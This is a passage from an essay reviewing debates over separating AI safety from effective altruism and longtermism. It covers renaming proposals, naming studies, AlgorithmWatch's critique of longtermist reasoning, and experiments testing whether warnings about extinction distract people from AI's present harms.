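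The sharpest criticism came from a reader who called the movement's AI safety work "a talent program for Anthropic" and said its basic strategy was not open to reconsideration. Someone else replied that effective altruists made up less than a quarter of the typical trust and safety team at a leading AI company, but more than 80% of the people on the least glamorous projects the replier had worked on. Both were describing personal impressions. The critic's objection still matters, because teaching people to question everything does little to check a community's conclusions if they all reach the same answer. The 2019 survey of effective altruists found that many had changed causes, mostly towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks. The memo's case would be stronger if the community also regularly persuaded people to leave AI for something else.

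Separation could also lead people to neglect problems that matter mainly for the far future. A reader of Alexander's essay pointed out that longtermists need existential risk to fall to a very low level and stay there, while someone who cares only about the present generation can be satisfied if it stays low for a lifetime. An independent AI safety movement might therefore consider its work finished long before a longtermist would. Longtermists could set up their own organisations for the remaining work, but might struggle to pay for them, as researchers on digital minds found when Good Ventures stopped funding their subject.

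### Renaming the movement

The 2022 proposal included a change of name, because the proposer wanted "effective altruism" to refer to helping poor people and animals, and thought "altruism" was a confusing label for preventing a disaster that would kill you too. Others replied that we call climate campaigners altruistic even when they expect to suffer from climate change themselves. They also thought it would be misleading to hide the connection between the causes, since many people had come to worry about extinction by asking how to help others most.

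A new name might make little difference to people who have never heard of the old one. In Rethink Priorities' American study, many respondents who saw only a name gave a neutral answer, and most of the ideas, but not longtermism, became more popular once they had a description. People also find it hard to guess which names will be popular. On Manifold, a website where users bet on predictions, the answer users favoured was wrong for four of six questions about the studies. For example, users wrongly expected the British public to prefer effective altruism to global catastrophic risk reduction, and effective giving to AI safety.

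"Existential risk" would be an awkward replacement for "longtermism", because Bostrom defined existential risk partly by the permanent loss of humanity's potential. "Global catastrophic risk" did well in the tests, but people may again complain that longtermists who use it are hiding their motive.

People can also drop one label and keep the other. Neel Nanda rejected longtermism in 2022 but felt no need to leave effective altruism. By 2025 some members had begun to call themselves "EA adjacent", but Nanda (2025) said in *Neel Nanda's Quick takes* that he still identified as an effective altruist, and that the fraud at FTX had no bearing on whether it is right to look for the most effective ways to do good.

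### What critics outside the movement want

None of these changes would satisfy critics who think that talk of superintelligence is itself the problem. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates the effects of automated systems on people's rights. They accept that future people matter and that AI poses long-term risks. Their objection is to the way longtermists and effective altruists reason about those risks, and they identify three faults:

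- **Determinism.** If we assume that superintelligence is coming, we ask how to control it and forget to ask whether we want it, or who should be allowed to build it.
- **False precision.** Estimates of AI risk are personal judgements about something that has never happened, unlike the odds of a coin toss. Multiplying even a 1% chance by an almost infinite number of future lives makes every present concern look trivial.
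- **False neutrality.** Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, so a focus on it seems impartial. But dignity, justice and rights are hard to express as numbers, and tend to disappear from the calculation.

Without longtermism, the case for AI safety would no longer depend on an almost infinite number of future lives, but it would still depend on subjective probabilities, since Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit analysis also relies on Ord's estimates. Dropping longtermism would not guarantee more attention to rights either, because a 5% chance that everyone alive will die can outweigh a great many present harms even if future generations are not counted.

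The charge of determinism applies to some people in AI safety much more than others. MIRI wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, which makes sense only if governments can stop it. Loi and colleagues also argue that companies like to discuss extinction because it doesn't threaten their profits, but the halt MIRI wants would directly threaten those profits. The argument works better against companies that warn of extinction while continuing to build more powerful systems.

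Loi and colleagues' stronger argument is that violations of human rights could weaken democracy, and that weaker democracies might then fail to cooperate against a threat to everyone's survival. They suspect that longtermists neglect such long causal chains because short ones are easier to model, but acknowledge that showing this would take empirical research. Longtermists have good reason to take the argument seriously, since institutions that can cope with unexpected dangers would be valuable for centuries. AlgorithmWatch's own work includes tools for assessing how AI systems affect fundamental rights, and research into whether chatbots mislead voters about regional elections.

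Many critics also believe that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI is already doing. A 2023 Nature editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* disputes, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this belief in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how much they would matter, though the questions differed somewhat between experiments.

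Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which people considered more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had seen. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop.

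Hoes and Gilardi provide good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget present harms. But their experiments compared two kinds of danger, not two reasons for caring about the same danger, so they don't show whether a longtermist argument would be more distracting than one about people alive today. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) found that people with longtermist beliefs value both present and future generations more than the general population does. So concern for the future and concern for the present seem to go together in ordinary people, although this doesn't show how they would divide a limited budget.

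Critics often worry more about governments and funders than about newspaper readers. A minister who creates an institute to test advanced models may have less money for enforcing discrimination law, even if voters care about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as people, contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's findings with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can hide documented harms. The review does not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. To find out, researchers would have to track budgets and staff over several years and compare them with what the same institutions would probably have done if nobody had warned them about extinction.
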